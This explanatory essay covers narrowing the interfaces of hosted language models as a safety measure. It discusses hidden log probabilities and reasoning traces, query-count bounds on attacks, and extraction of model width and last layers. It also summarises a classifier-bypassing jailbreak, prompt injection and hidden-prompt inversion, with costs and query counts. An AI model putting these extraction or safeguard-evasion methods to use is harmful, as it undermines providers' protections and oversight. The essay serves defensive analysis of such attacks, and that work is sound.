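# Restricting the interfaces of deployed AI models as a safety measure

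## What is a model's interface, and what does it mean to narrow it?

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own computers, and customers use them remotely through an interface. The interface determines what users can send to the model, what they get back, what they can change in the model and which actions the model can take.

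An interface restriction limits any of those four things regardless of a request's content. Such limits are attractive because nobody has to judge, and possibly misjudge, whether a particular request is dangerous. Their main drawback is that they also restrict honest users. For example, a provider that refuses all messages above a certain length will refuse a novelist's manuscript as well as an attacker's prompt.

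A provider can limit a model's interface only while it controls the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and whoever runs it chooses its interface.

### One request, from input to reply

Suppose an online shop has built a support assistant on a hosted model, and a customer types that a parcel has not arrived. The shop's software puts the message in a request and sends it to the model's provider through an API, the programming interface for using a hosted model. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the company's reference page for such requests, lists some thirty fields that the shop can fill in. Many concern billing, storage and speed, and the others make up most of what a provider could narrow.

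The messages come first, and each has a role. The shop writes its standing instructions as "developer" or "system" messages, which take precedence over the customer's "user" messages. Replies from earlier in the conversation go back in as "assistant" messages. OpenAI presumes that the model wrote these, though the shop's software sends them. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. In Anthropic's API for its Claude models, a request can end with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continues from its last word. Anthropic describes prefilling as a way to constrain part of the response, and models that do not support it return an error.

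All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Providers measure it in tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. When a conversation outgrows the window, OpenAI rejects the request by default, but the shop can choose a setting that drops the oldest items instead.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

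p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which OpenAI lets customers set between 0 and 2. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at 2, so a higher temperature makes the text more random. Some APIs also offer a logit bias, which lets the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before the software picks one. OpenAI's page for this kind of request doesn't list a logit bias field.

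The shop can also request log probabilities, the logarithms of the p_i. For each position in the reply, OpenAI returns them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens. In the example, at a temperature of 1, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which have the same spacing as the logits. The recipient therefore has the model's logits for the listed tokens, apart from one unknown constant added to them all. This information is of no use to a customer waiting for a parcel, but it may be very useful to a developer who wants to know how sure the model was, or to someone trying to copy the model.

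Many current models write a reasoning trace before the visible answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains that the industry has made these traces sound exotic when they are just text that software routes into a separate stream. OpenAI does not show customers the trace. According to its *Reasoning models* guide, they can get a count of the hidden tokens, a summary, and an encrypted copy that they can send back with the next request but cannot read. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens, which also take up room in the context window. In one sample reply in the guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer sees about a seventh of the output they pay for.

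The shop also decides the format of the reply. It can accept free text or require structured output, which must fit a fixed template such as a form with named fields and permitted values. If the shop has supplied tool schemas, which describe the actions a model may call and the arguments each accepts, the model can instead reply with a call to look up order 5521. The shop's code runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues from there. OpenAI also offers ready-made tools such as web search, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. A model that works through a task by making a series of such calls is an agent.

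Fine-tuning happens outside any single request. The customer supplies its own examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer then sends requests to the altered model.

Both companies can narrow this interface. The provider caps the list of log probabilities at 20, and the shop decides whether to request any and whether to show them to its customers. A restriction by the provider applies to all of the provider's customers, but one by the shop protects only the shop's own product, so an attacker can avoid it by opening an account with the provider.

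### Four groups of restrictions

It helps to sort restrictions by what they limit, because the groups differ in the harm they mostly address.

| What the restriction limits | Examples | Main harm addressed |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Message length, context window, prefilling, logit bias, menus in place of free text | Harmful assistance |
| What comes out | Token probabilities, reasoning traces, length and format of replies | Theft of model information or abilities; for length and format, harmful assistance |
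| What customers can change | Fine-tuning | Harmful assistance from a model that has lost its safeguards |
| What the model can do | Choice of tools, permitted arguments, number of actions | Hijacking of an agent |

Harmful assistance is help that the provider's rules forbid, such as help with malware or a weapon. Users who want it usually need a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Limiting how users can shape the input leaves them fewer jailbreaks to try. Customers who can fine-tune the model may instead be able to train the safeguards away.

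Theft is possible even if every reply is harmless. A rival can learn facts about the model's construction from the numbers it returns. The rival can also collect many ordinary replies and use them for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it gains the original's abilities. Reasoning traces are attractive for distillation because they contain the working as well as the answer.

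In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to hijack the model and make it act against its user. If an agent has no means of sending money, a thief cannot make it do so, even with instructions that take it over completely.

The groups correspond only loosely to the harms. For example, an attacker can also use token probabilities to see which of two failed jailbreaks came closer to working, so hiding them may make attacks harder as well as protect the model from imitators.

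### Where the idea comes from

Shevlane named the general approach in *Structured access* (2022). Instead of publishing a model for anyone to copy, the developer keeps it and allows only controlled interactions with it. The aim is to let people use the model's safe capabilities while keeping the dangerous ones out of general reach. The developer therefore has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hidden token probabilities and closed fine-tuning matter for safety because of this second requirement, since a stolen copy has no restrictions on it.

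*Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by the model providers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, suggests enforcing usage rules through rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. The statement also allows for "other mitigations", but none of the four it names narrows the interface in the sense used here.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers what a developer should do if a model proves dangerous after release. It sets out five classes of response: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. It suggests shortening the context window, so that the model can draw on less of what came before, and cutting fine-tuning. It also suggests resetting sessions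 after a set number of prompts and limiting the model's ability to set itself new goals or carry out tasks. It counts limits on tools as restrictions on uses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopts the five classes in almost the same words.

O'Brien and colleagues were considering temporary restrictions for emergencies. In one of their scenarios, journalists discover that agents built on a model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts, exempts safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and lifts the cap after several months. Hiding a model's reasoning, by contrast, is a standing condition of service, and customers don't build products around a feature they have never had. O'Brien and colleagues argue for having partial restrictions ready as an alternative to shutdown because a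 capability becomes harder to withdraw as more products rely on it. Their report relies on reasoning and invented scenarios, so it offers proposals but no evidence that, say, a shorter context window would have stopped anyone. Its table of responses also has no entry for token probabilities or reasoning traces, presumably because the concern was catastrophe rather than theft.

### What an interface restriction is not

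The classes in *Deployment corrections* mix interface restrictions with other safeguards, as most lists of safety measures do. Four of the other safeguards are similar enough to interface restrictions to be confused with them.

Safety training changes how a model tends to respond but does not narrow its interface. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues group it with a smaller context window, because the user loses a capability either way. But they concede that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability. Training of this kind therefore seems to be safety training, since the right wording may still bring out the ability, whereas no wording can restore a field removed from the API.

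A content filter blocks requests or replies based on their content. To the customer, this can look the same as a length limit, because in both cases the reply may break off in the middle. OpenAI's API labels an incomplete reply with the reason, which may be the output cap, the content filter or one of a few other causes. Without the label, the way to tell a filter from a length limit is to ask whether a harmless text of the same length would have got through.

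Rate limits restrict how much a customer can do in a given time, as a cap on tool calls per hour would. OpenAI's setting for the maximum number of built-in tool calls in one response is also a numerical cap, but it is an interface restriction because it limits what the model can do with each request, however rarely the customer sends one.

Identity checks decide who gets access. A provider can combine them with interface restrictions, keeping the default interface narrow and making exceptions for people it knows. OpenAI restricts its interface by withholding the raw reasoning trace from its API customers in general. It says in *Reasoning models* that they may have to verify their organisation before they can see summaries from its latest models, "to ensure safe deployment". O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that lets outside auditors, but not other users, fine-tune a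 model.

### Narrowing a support assistant step by step

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide advises developers to narrow the interfaces of their products by limiting how much text a user can enter and how many tokens the model can return, and by narrowing the range of inputs and outputs, preferably to trusted sources. For example, a validated dropdown field can be safer than an open text box, and existing vetted material can be safer than a newly written answer. The guide also recommends other kinds of measures, such as moderation, human review and having users log in.

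OpenAI gives reasons for some of this advice but no measurements for any of it. It says that short inputs help against prompt injection, and it seems to count a user telling the assistant to disregard its instructions as prompt injection. Under the narrower definition above, that is an attempted jailbreak. The advice on output length also suits reasoning models poorly, because their cap counts hidden reasoning as well as visible text. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for both when they start experimenting. A shop that set the cap at 200 to keep answers brief might pay for 200 tokens of reasoning and receive no answer.

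The support assistant's widest interface is an open chat in which customers can type anything at any length. The model answers in free text and can look up orders and issue refunds. Anyone who finds the chat window can use a general-purpose model at the shop's expense, and can try to get it to write malware or issue a refund they aren't owed.

The shop might start by removing the refund tool and limiting the order lookup to the logged-in customer's orders. Nobody could then talk the model into paying out money or reading a stranger's address, because the shop's code doesn't allow either. The model could still do everything it can do with words alone.

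The shop can next limit length, for example to 300 characters of input and 200 tokens of visible text in each reply, with its own software enforcing the output limit. The input limit keeps out pasted documents with instructions buried in them and very long jailbreaks, and the output limit keeps users from getting a complete program in one reply. Users can still ask a short forbidden question and get a short answer, and a patient user can ask for a long text in pieces.

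The third step replaces the free text in the model's reply with a form. The form has one field, the number of a help article, and the shop's software displays that article. OpenAI gives this as an example of returning vetted material. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10^1000 different replies of 200 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish but many of them harmful. If the shop has 300 articles, the form reduces this to 300 possible replies, all of which someone at the shop has read. A customer can still type a jailbreak, and it may work on the model, but the worst it can do is make the software display the wrong article.

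Last, a menu replaces the text box, and the customer picks "delivery", then "parcel late". The customer's own words no longer reach the model, so the customer has no way to jailbreak it. The model also has very little left to do, since a table linking menu entries to articles would work as well and cost less. A customer whose parcel arrived on time but contained the wrong item could have explained the problem in the open chat, but may find no menu entry that fits.

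### Telling a safety measure from a business decision

Outsiders can't easily tell why a provider has narrowed an interface. Hiding a reasoning trace, for example, may keep dangerous text from the public, keep a rival from copying the model, or both. A restriction therefore counts as a deliberate safety measure only if the provider has publicly given a safety reason for it. This test doesn't measure effectiveness, so a restriction that meets it may do nothing, and a limit introduced to save money may still hinder an attacker.

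Hidden reasoning passes the test, because OpenAI writes in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows reasoning tokens only in summarised form for safety. But motives can be mixed, and anyone applying the test has to record all of them. When OpenAI first hid the reasoning of its o1 models in 2024, competitive advantage was among the reasons it gave. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took that to mean keeping other companies from training on the traces, and called the policy a big step backwards for people who build on the models.

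By contrast, OpenAI's reference page gives the ceiling of 20 log probabilities without explaining it. Unless an explanation turns up elsewhere, the ceiling counts as a restriction with no stated reason.

That proviso matters because companies give their reasons in some places and not in others. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the dates on which the company is closing self-serve fine-tuning, the last in January 2027, but gives no reason. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, in which OpenAI gave a reason other than safety: newer models follow instructions better, and prompting them has become cheaper and faster than training them.

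## How does hiding information raise the cost of an attack?

Hiding part of a model's output leaves an attacker with less information, whatever the provider's motive. This matters because many attacks are searches in which the attacker tries an input, reads the response, adjusts the input and tries again. Opening a combination lock can work the same way. If a three-digit lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries, ten for each dial. If the lock is silent, the thief may need to try all 1,000 combinations. The thief can still open the silent lock eventually, so its value depends on how fast the thief can turn the dials and whether anyone is watching.

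### Withholding scores from classifiers

Years before today's chatbots, security researchers studied this trade-off in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, can return only a label ("spam") or add a confidence score ("spam, 97.31%"). Amazon's prediction service once returned such scores to 16 significant digits.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied classifiers that they had set up in their own accounts with Amazon and another provider, BigML. Copying one of the Amazon classifiers took 650 queries and cost about seven cents. They then tested what they considered the most obvious defence, returning labels without scores. Without scores, copying simple two-way classifiers took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For classifiers with more categories, the average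 was 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as with scores.

Even after a hundredfold increase, the 26,000 queries cost only $2.60 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. The defence worked better for small neural networks. Copies made with about 108,000 queries agreed with the originals on 99% of test inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a more thorough attack would be cheaper than paying for predictions. That would deter someone who wants to avoid the fees, but not someone who wants a copy of an intrusion detector to practise evading it.

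Labels also reveal more than people had assumed. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, studied attempts to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Revealing that can be damaging in itself, for instance if everyone in the data has cancer. Several published defences disguised the confidence scores but left the labels unchanged. On one data set, such a defence cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 84% to 50%, no better than chance. An attack that used only labels was right 80% of the time with or without the defence. For image classifiers, label-only attacks matched score-based ones with about 2,500 queries per record, which cost about 25 cents.

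The defences that did work changed the model's training. One was differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, and another was a strong penalty on large parameters. Both made the models less accurate unless the developers could start from a model trained on other data. These experiments used small models that had memorised much of their training data, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper, adds that label-only attacks typically need many queries and can't easily identify which records were in the training data without many false alarms.

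Withholding scores made copying a model 50 to 100 times as expensive but barely hindered membership attacks. To predict how much a restriction will hinder an attack, a provider needs a measure of how much a reply reveals.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory measures information in bits. Suppose a friend thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and you try to find it with yes-or-no questions. You start with 10 bits of uncertainty, because each bit of information halves the possibilities and 2^10 is 1,024. Asking "is it above 512?" gives you 1 bit, and ten questions that each halve the remaining numbers are enough to find the answer. Asking "is it above 1,000?" first gives you only about 0.16 bits on average, since the answer is nearly always no. If your friend answers "is it above 512?" wrongly 11% of the time, at random, the answer gives you only about half a bit.

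The general name for this quantity is mutual information. For a secret S and a reply R,

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret before the reply and H(S|R) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. If the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, H(S) is log2 K.

Mutual information measures only what a reply reveals about the secret, so ten pages on another subject contribute 0 bits. A field in the reply also adds nothing if the rest of the reply already reveals the same facts, as was roughly the case with scores and labels in the membership attacks. Hiding log probabilities or a reasoning trace therefore hinders an attacker only to the extent that the hidden material would reveal something useful that the visible answer doesn't.

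### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this measure to language models. Their main theorem gives a minimum number of queries for any attack:

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

Here N is the number of queries, ε is the probability of failure that the attacker accepts, and I is the maximum number of bits about the target that one query can leak. If a provider halves I, the minimum number of queries doubles.

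They tested the relationship by trying to get a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions, to jailbreak it, and to recover text that they had trained it to forget. The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in the paper), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for the jailbreaks. The attacker saw the answer alone, with logits, with the model's reasoning, or with both, and could make up to 2,000 queries.

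Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models lay between −0.97 and −1.03 for adaptive attacks, which use each reply to choose the next input, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that only tried paraphrases of prepared requests. This makes sense, because hiding the logits doesn't hinder an attacker who never looks at them.

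According to the paper's summary of its results, an attack took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because the paper gives different figures elsewhere. It says that revealing both logits and reasoning cuts the number of queries roughly tenfold. It also says that the typical jailbreak went from "thousands" of queries to tens, which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000.

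In the same study, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the estimated leak and raised the number of queries the attack needed. A provider could therefore fix the temperature at a low value as a further restriction, though its customers would get more repetitive text.

### The theorem is wrong for a two-valued secret

Suppose the secret is a yes or no, both equally likely, and the model's reply reveals it. The reply leaks 1 bit, which is the whole secret, so the attacker needs only one query. But for a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives log2(100)/1, or about 6.6, which would mean the attacker needs seven queries.

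The formula fails for noisy leaks too. If each reply independently points to the right answer 68.4% of the time, it leaks 0.1 bits. An attacker who collects 39 such replies and goes with the majority will be right more than 99% of the time, although the formula gives a minimum of 67 replies.

Near the end of the proof, Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the uncertainty remaining after a successful attack is less than log2(1/ε), then mistakenly treat log2(1/ε) as the least information the attacker must have gathered. The information an attacker needs also depends on how much there was to find out at the start, and the formula has no term for that. The version they published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, contains the same theorem. Other researchers have begun to rely on it. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, uses the formula unchanged,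 even for two-valued targets.

A sound version follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain in plain terms. Suppose the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, so the attacker starts with log2 K bits of uncertainty. At the end the attacker makes a guess that is wrong with probability at most ε. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, at most log2 K bits of uncertainty remain, but this happens only a fraction ε of the time. The average uncertainty left over is therefore at most 1 + ε log2 K, and the queries must have supplied the rest:

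N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I

Suppose a developer unwisely puts a secret code in a model's hidden instructions. The code has eight characters, each one of 32 symbols, so there are 2^40 possible codes, about a trillion. An attacker who accepts a 5% chance of failure needs 0.95 × 40 − 1 = 37 bits of information about the code. If each query leaks 0.1 bits, that takes at least 370 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that showing logits or reasoning adds about half a bit per query, which would raise the leak to about 0.6 bits and lower the minimum to about 62 queries.

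This bound is useless for a two-valued secret because its right-hand side is negative. Scarlett and Cevher give a sharper bound for that case, N ≥ (1 − H2(ε)) / I, where H2(ε) is the uncertainty about an event with probability ε. At a failure rate of 1%, the numerator is about 0.92.

| Possible secrets | Accepted failure rate | Bits leaked per query | Minimum queries, Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | Minimum queries, Fano's inequality |
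|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1 | 67 | 10 |
| 2^40 | 5% | 0.1 | 44 | 370 |
| 2^40 | 5% | 0.6 | 8 | 62 |

The original formula thus overstates the protection for a small secret. For a large secret, it gives a valid lower bound, but one far below the actual minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the Fano version for targets with many possible values, and note that their simpler formula follows from it if K is large enough. At a failure rate of 1%, K has to be at least 211. Hidden instructions and forgotten articles easily meet that threshold, but a jailbreak doesn't, because they treat it as a yes-or-no target.

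Both versions give the minimum number of queries, and a real attack may need many more. A provider that wants to rely on them must set I to the most that any query could leak at any stage of the attack, since later queries can be better aimed than the first. This value must also cover everything the attacker can observe, including things that aren't fields in the API. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) inferred details of how providers run their models from token timing alone.

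### How far to trust the measurements

The problem with the theorem doesn't undermine the slopes near −1. The Fano version also makes the number of queries inversely proportional to the leak, so the experiments fit it equally well.

The estimates of the leak are less convincing. Kaneko and Baldwin count a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flags the text of the reply as harmful. The reply therefore completely determines the target, so showing the attacker logits or reasoning as well can't increase the mutual information. Any increase measured for jailbreaks presumably comes from the estimation method, which trains a small neural network to find a value that the true leak should exceed. Kaneko and Baldwin call this conservative, but it is risky for a provider, because if the true leak is larger than the estimate, attackers need fewer queries than the provider thinks.

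The query counts may also not apply to current products. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and the OLMo models are small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models reasoned only because the prompt told them to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model trained to produce a reasoning trace, and it was tested only for jailbreaks. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what providers gain by hiding the much longer traces of today's reasoning models. A moderation classifier may also flag replies that are useless to a criminal and miss useful ones.

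On my reading of the evidence, hiding a signal that attackers use slows adaptive attacks, but nobody has measured well how much it slows them for current models.

### Queries have to cost the attacker something

Requiring more queries deters an attacker only if the provider limits queries, charges enough for them or monitors them. In the example of the secret code, hiding information raised the minimum number of queries from 62 to 370. At ten queries a second, the attack then takes at least 37 seconds instead of 6. At a twentieth of a cent per query, it costs at least 19 cents instead of 3. But if the provider allows 20 queries a day, the attack takes at least 19 days instead of 4, and if it bans an account after 20 suspicious queries, the attacker needs at least 19 accounts instead of 4.

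MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article by the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, calculates an attacker's best possible rate of progress as the number of bits per query times the number of queries per hour. A provider that wants to show log probabilities to developers could therefore compensate by allowing fewer queries. The article also warns that making attacks take more queries doesn't help if the provider's moderation is so weak that simple requests get through.

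A query limit has to apply across all of an attacker's accounts. Choquette-Choo and colleagues thought that query limits would probably fail against membership inference attacks because an attacker can open many accounts. Identity checks make it harder to do so, which strengthens rate limits and bans.

A provider also can't hide everything, because users can normally tell whether they got an answer. An attacker learns at most 1 bit per attempt this way, and much less when nearly every attempt fails, but that can still be enough. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past the classifiers guarding models from Anthropic and OpenAI knowing only whether each attempt was blocked.

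The queries cost too little to be an obstacle. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's summary of the work, the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. Expertise was a larger barrier, since developing the method took months, and account bans might have been a larger one still. The attempts set off a great many flags, but the OpenAI tests ran on accounts exempt from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have ended the attack on a standard account.

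Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, as well as judging each one separately. They advise combining checks during a conversation with later analysis, using several sources of data, and applying both simple rules and analysis of user behavior. They also want providers to assume that some interactions will get past the safeguards, and to design the whole system to stay secure when that happens. This monitoring should work best against jailbreaks, because failed attempts look suspicious. Someone copying a model can ask ordinary questions, so the provider may have to detect the copying from the number and pattern of questions alone.

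## What is gained and lost when providers hide token probabilities?

Customers of OpenAI and Google could once get log probabilities for the companies' best models. In 2024 two groups of researchers found that these numbers could be used to work out part of a model's construction. OpenAI now withholds them for its most capable models and Google for its Gemini 3 models, including from customers who used them for ordinary purposes.

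### Why the scores reveal a model's width

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called hidden vectors. To choose the next token, it multiplies its last hidden vector h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits:

z = Wh

The length of h, called the model's hidden size or width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, computes 32,000 logits from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

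A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows what follows from this. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts then give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits | Logits minus the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 2, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) | (0, −2, 1, 2) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) | (0, 0, 5, 0) |

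An outsider who sees only the logits can see that C's are twice A's plus B's. The logits for every further prompt will also be a mixture of A's and B's, because every hidden vector of length 2 is a mixture of the first two. The rank of a collection of lists is the size of the largest group in it where no list is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stops growing at 2, which is the hidden size, and in a model with a hidden size of 4,096 it stops at 4,096.

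APIs return log probabilities instead of logits, which adds an unknown constant to every score in a list. Subtracting one token's score from all the others removes the constant, and the last column of the table shows that the pattern is still there. Because computers round numbers, the researchers working with real data look for the point after which new lists add only rounding error.

### What the researchers took from OpenAI's models

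Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried the method on six open models. For five of them, it gave the correct hidden size or was off by one. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, they then used log probabilities and a logit bias to find the hidden size of five of its hosted models. They also recovered the last layer, the matrix W, of two of them. OpenAI confirmed the sizes.

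| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues kept the last two sizes secret at OpenAI's request, but a group at the University of Southern California found the same weakness independently and published a guess. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 lists from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the rank levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. Designers usually choose powers of two, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that some faulty outputs had inflated their estimate. Most known models of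 that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo uses about that many for each token, though its total could be much higher if it activates only some of its parameters at a time.

Neither group obtained a working copy of a model. The last layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, just under 2% in LLaMA 7B (about 131 million of some 7 billion). Even that layer can't be recovered exactly. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged, so an outsider can't tell which version the model uses. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered W only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. They did not recover the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden vector, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

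Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer, although it might help with other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing the hidden size wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. So the direct loss to OpenAI was small, mostly a clue to how large its models were. Carlini and colleagues were more worried that anyone could extract exact parameters from a commercial model at all.

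### Ways of blocking the attack

All of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues developed require a logit bias. Log probabilities make them about ten times cheaper, because an attacker with both can directly read scores that would otherwise take many queries to determine. A provider could therefore allow either feature but forbid using both in the same request. Honest customers would lose little, since few need both at once. But this would only raise the cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's last layer from about $2,000 to about $20,000, which a rival company could easily pay.

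Finlayson and colleagues add that some of the work has to be done only once. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, reading a full list of 100,000 scores took about 20,000 requests at five log probabilities per request. Once somebody has mapped the model's possible outputs, each further list takes only about 800 requests, and that person can share the map.

Removing the logit bias works better, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of probabilities without it. But developers could then no longer use it to suppress unwanted words or keep replies within a permitted format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack while still letting developers suppress unwanted words.

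Another possible defense is to add random noise to the logits, but enough noise to defeat the attack could make the model less useful to everyone. Limiting requests per prompt would leave the scores accurate. The attack needs at least as many scores for each prompt as the model has hidden dimensions, so with five scores per request, a cap of about 410 biased requests per prompt would protect a model with 2,048 hidden dimensions. However, the provider couldn't base the cap on the model's real number of hidden dimensions without revealing that number. It would also have to pool records of all customers' queries to catch attackers with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Detecting suspicious patterns of queries would avoid a fixed cap, but attackers have often evaded such detectors in other areas of machine learning.

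Providers can also disguise a model's hidden size, the more useful fact for a rival, without taking any features away from users. Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 with extra dimensions containing faint noise, so that its hidden size appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. The noise was too weak to change the model's predictions noticeably.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers say only that the changes were similar to defences they had suggested and made the attack harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI had left a slower route open and was relying on its inefficiency for protection. OpenAI had already restricted access to log probabilities in 2023, when it stopped returning them for the text of a customer's own prompt.

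Providers can stop the known attacks on the last layer by removing the logit bias option, so they don't have to hide log probabilities to protect it. The case for hiding them has to rest on the other things they reveal.

### Hidden prompts and training data

Token probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt, such as the standing instructions that a shop gives its support assistant. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recovered 60% of a set of hidden coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word. It used log probabilities for about 4,000 tokens at each of up to 64 steps of a reply. The best earlier method, which used only the text of replies, recovered 17%, so hiding the probabilities would have protected more than two fifths of these prompts.

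The benefit is smaller for other models and prompts. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Nazir and colleagues recovered 22% of the coding prompts and only 5% of a set of general requests to an assistant. They suspect the model's more thorough safety training makes recovery harder. All their targets were open-weight models. A hosted model that lists 20 log probabilities and offers no logit bias returns far too few scores for their method.

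Even a list of 20 can reveal information about the input, however. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict many details of the input that the user didn't ask about. The predictions were better than chance with as few as 100 examples to learn from, but they may still be too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

Models can also leak text memorised from their training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proposes measuring how well a model protects a passage with a number, b, where an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to make the model output the passage. The calculation assumes a worst-case attacker who can always choose the best sampling settings. If the correct next token is the model's r-th most likely, this attacker gets it with a probability of at most 1/r.

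Suppose a protected passage has ten tokens, of which eight are the model's first choice, one is its second choice and one is its fourth. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at most 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3 and extraction takes about eight attempts. A real attacker will usually need more attempts because they don't know the ranks.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of book passages that their worst-case attacker could extract from Llama 3.1 8B at b = 32, or about 4 billion attempts. Combining instruction training with training against memorisation cut that share from 20% to 0.4%. Restricting how many probabilities the API returns lowered the measured risk further. But if every token in a passage is the model's first choice, b is 0, and a model that always picks the most likely token will recite the passage from its opening words. Hiding the probabilities can't prevent that,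 but training or an output filter might.

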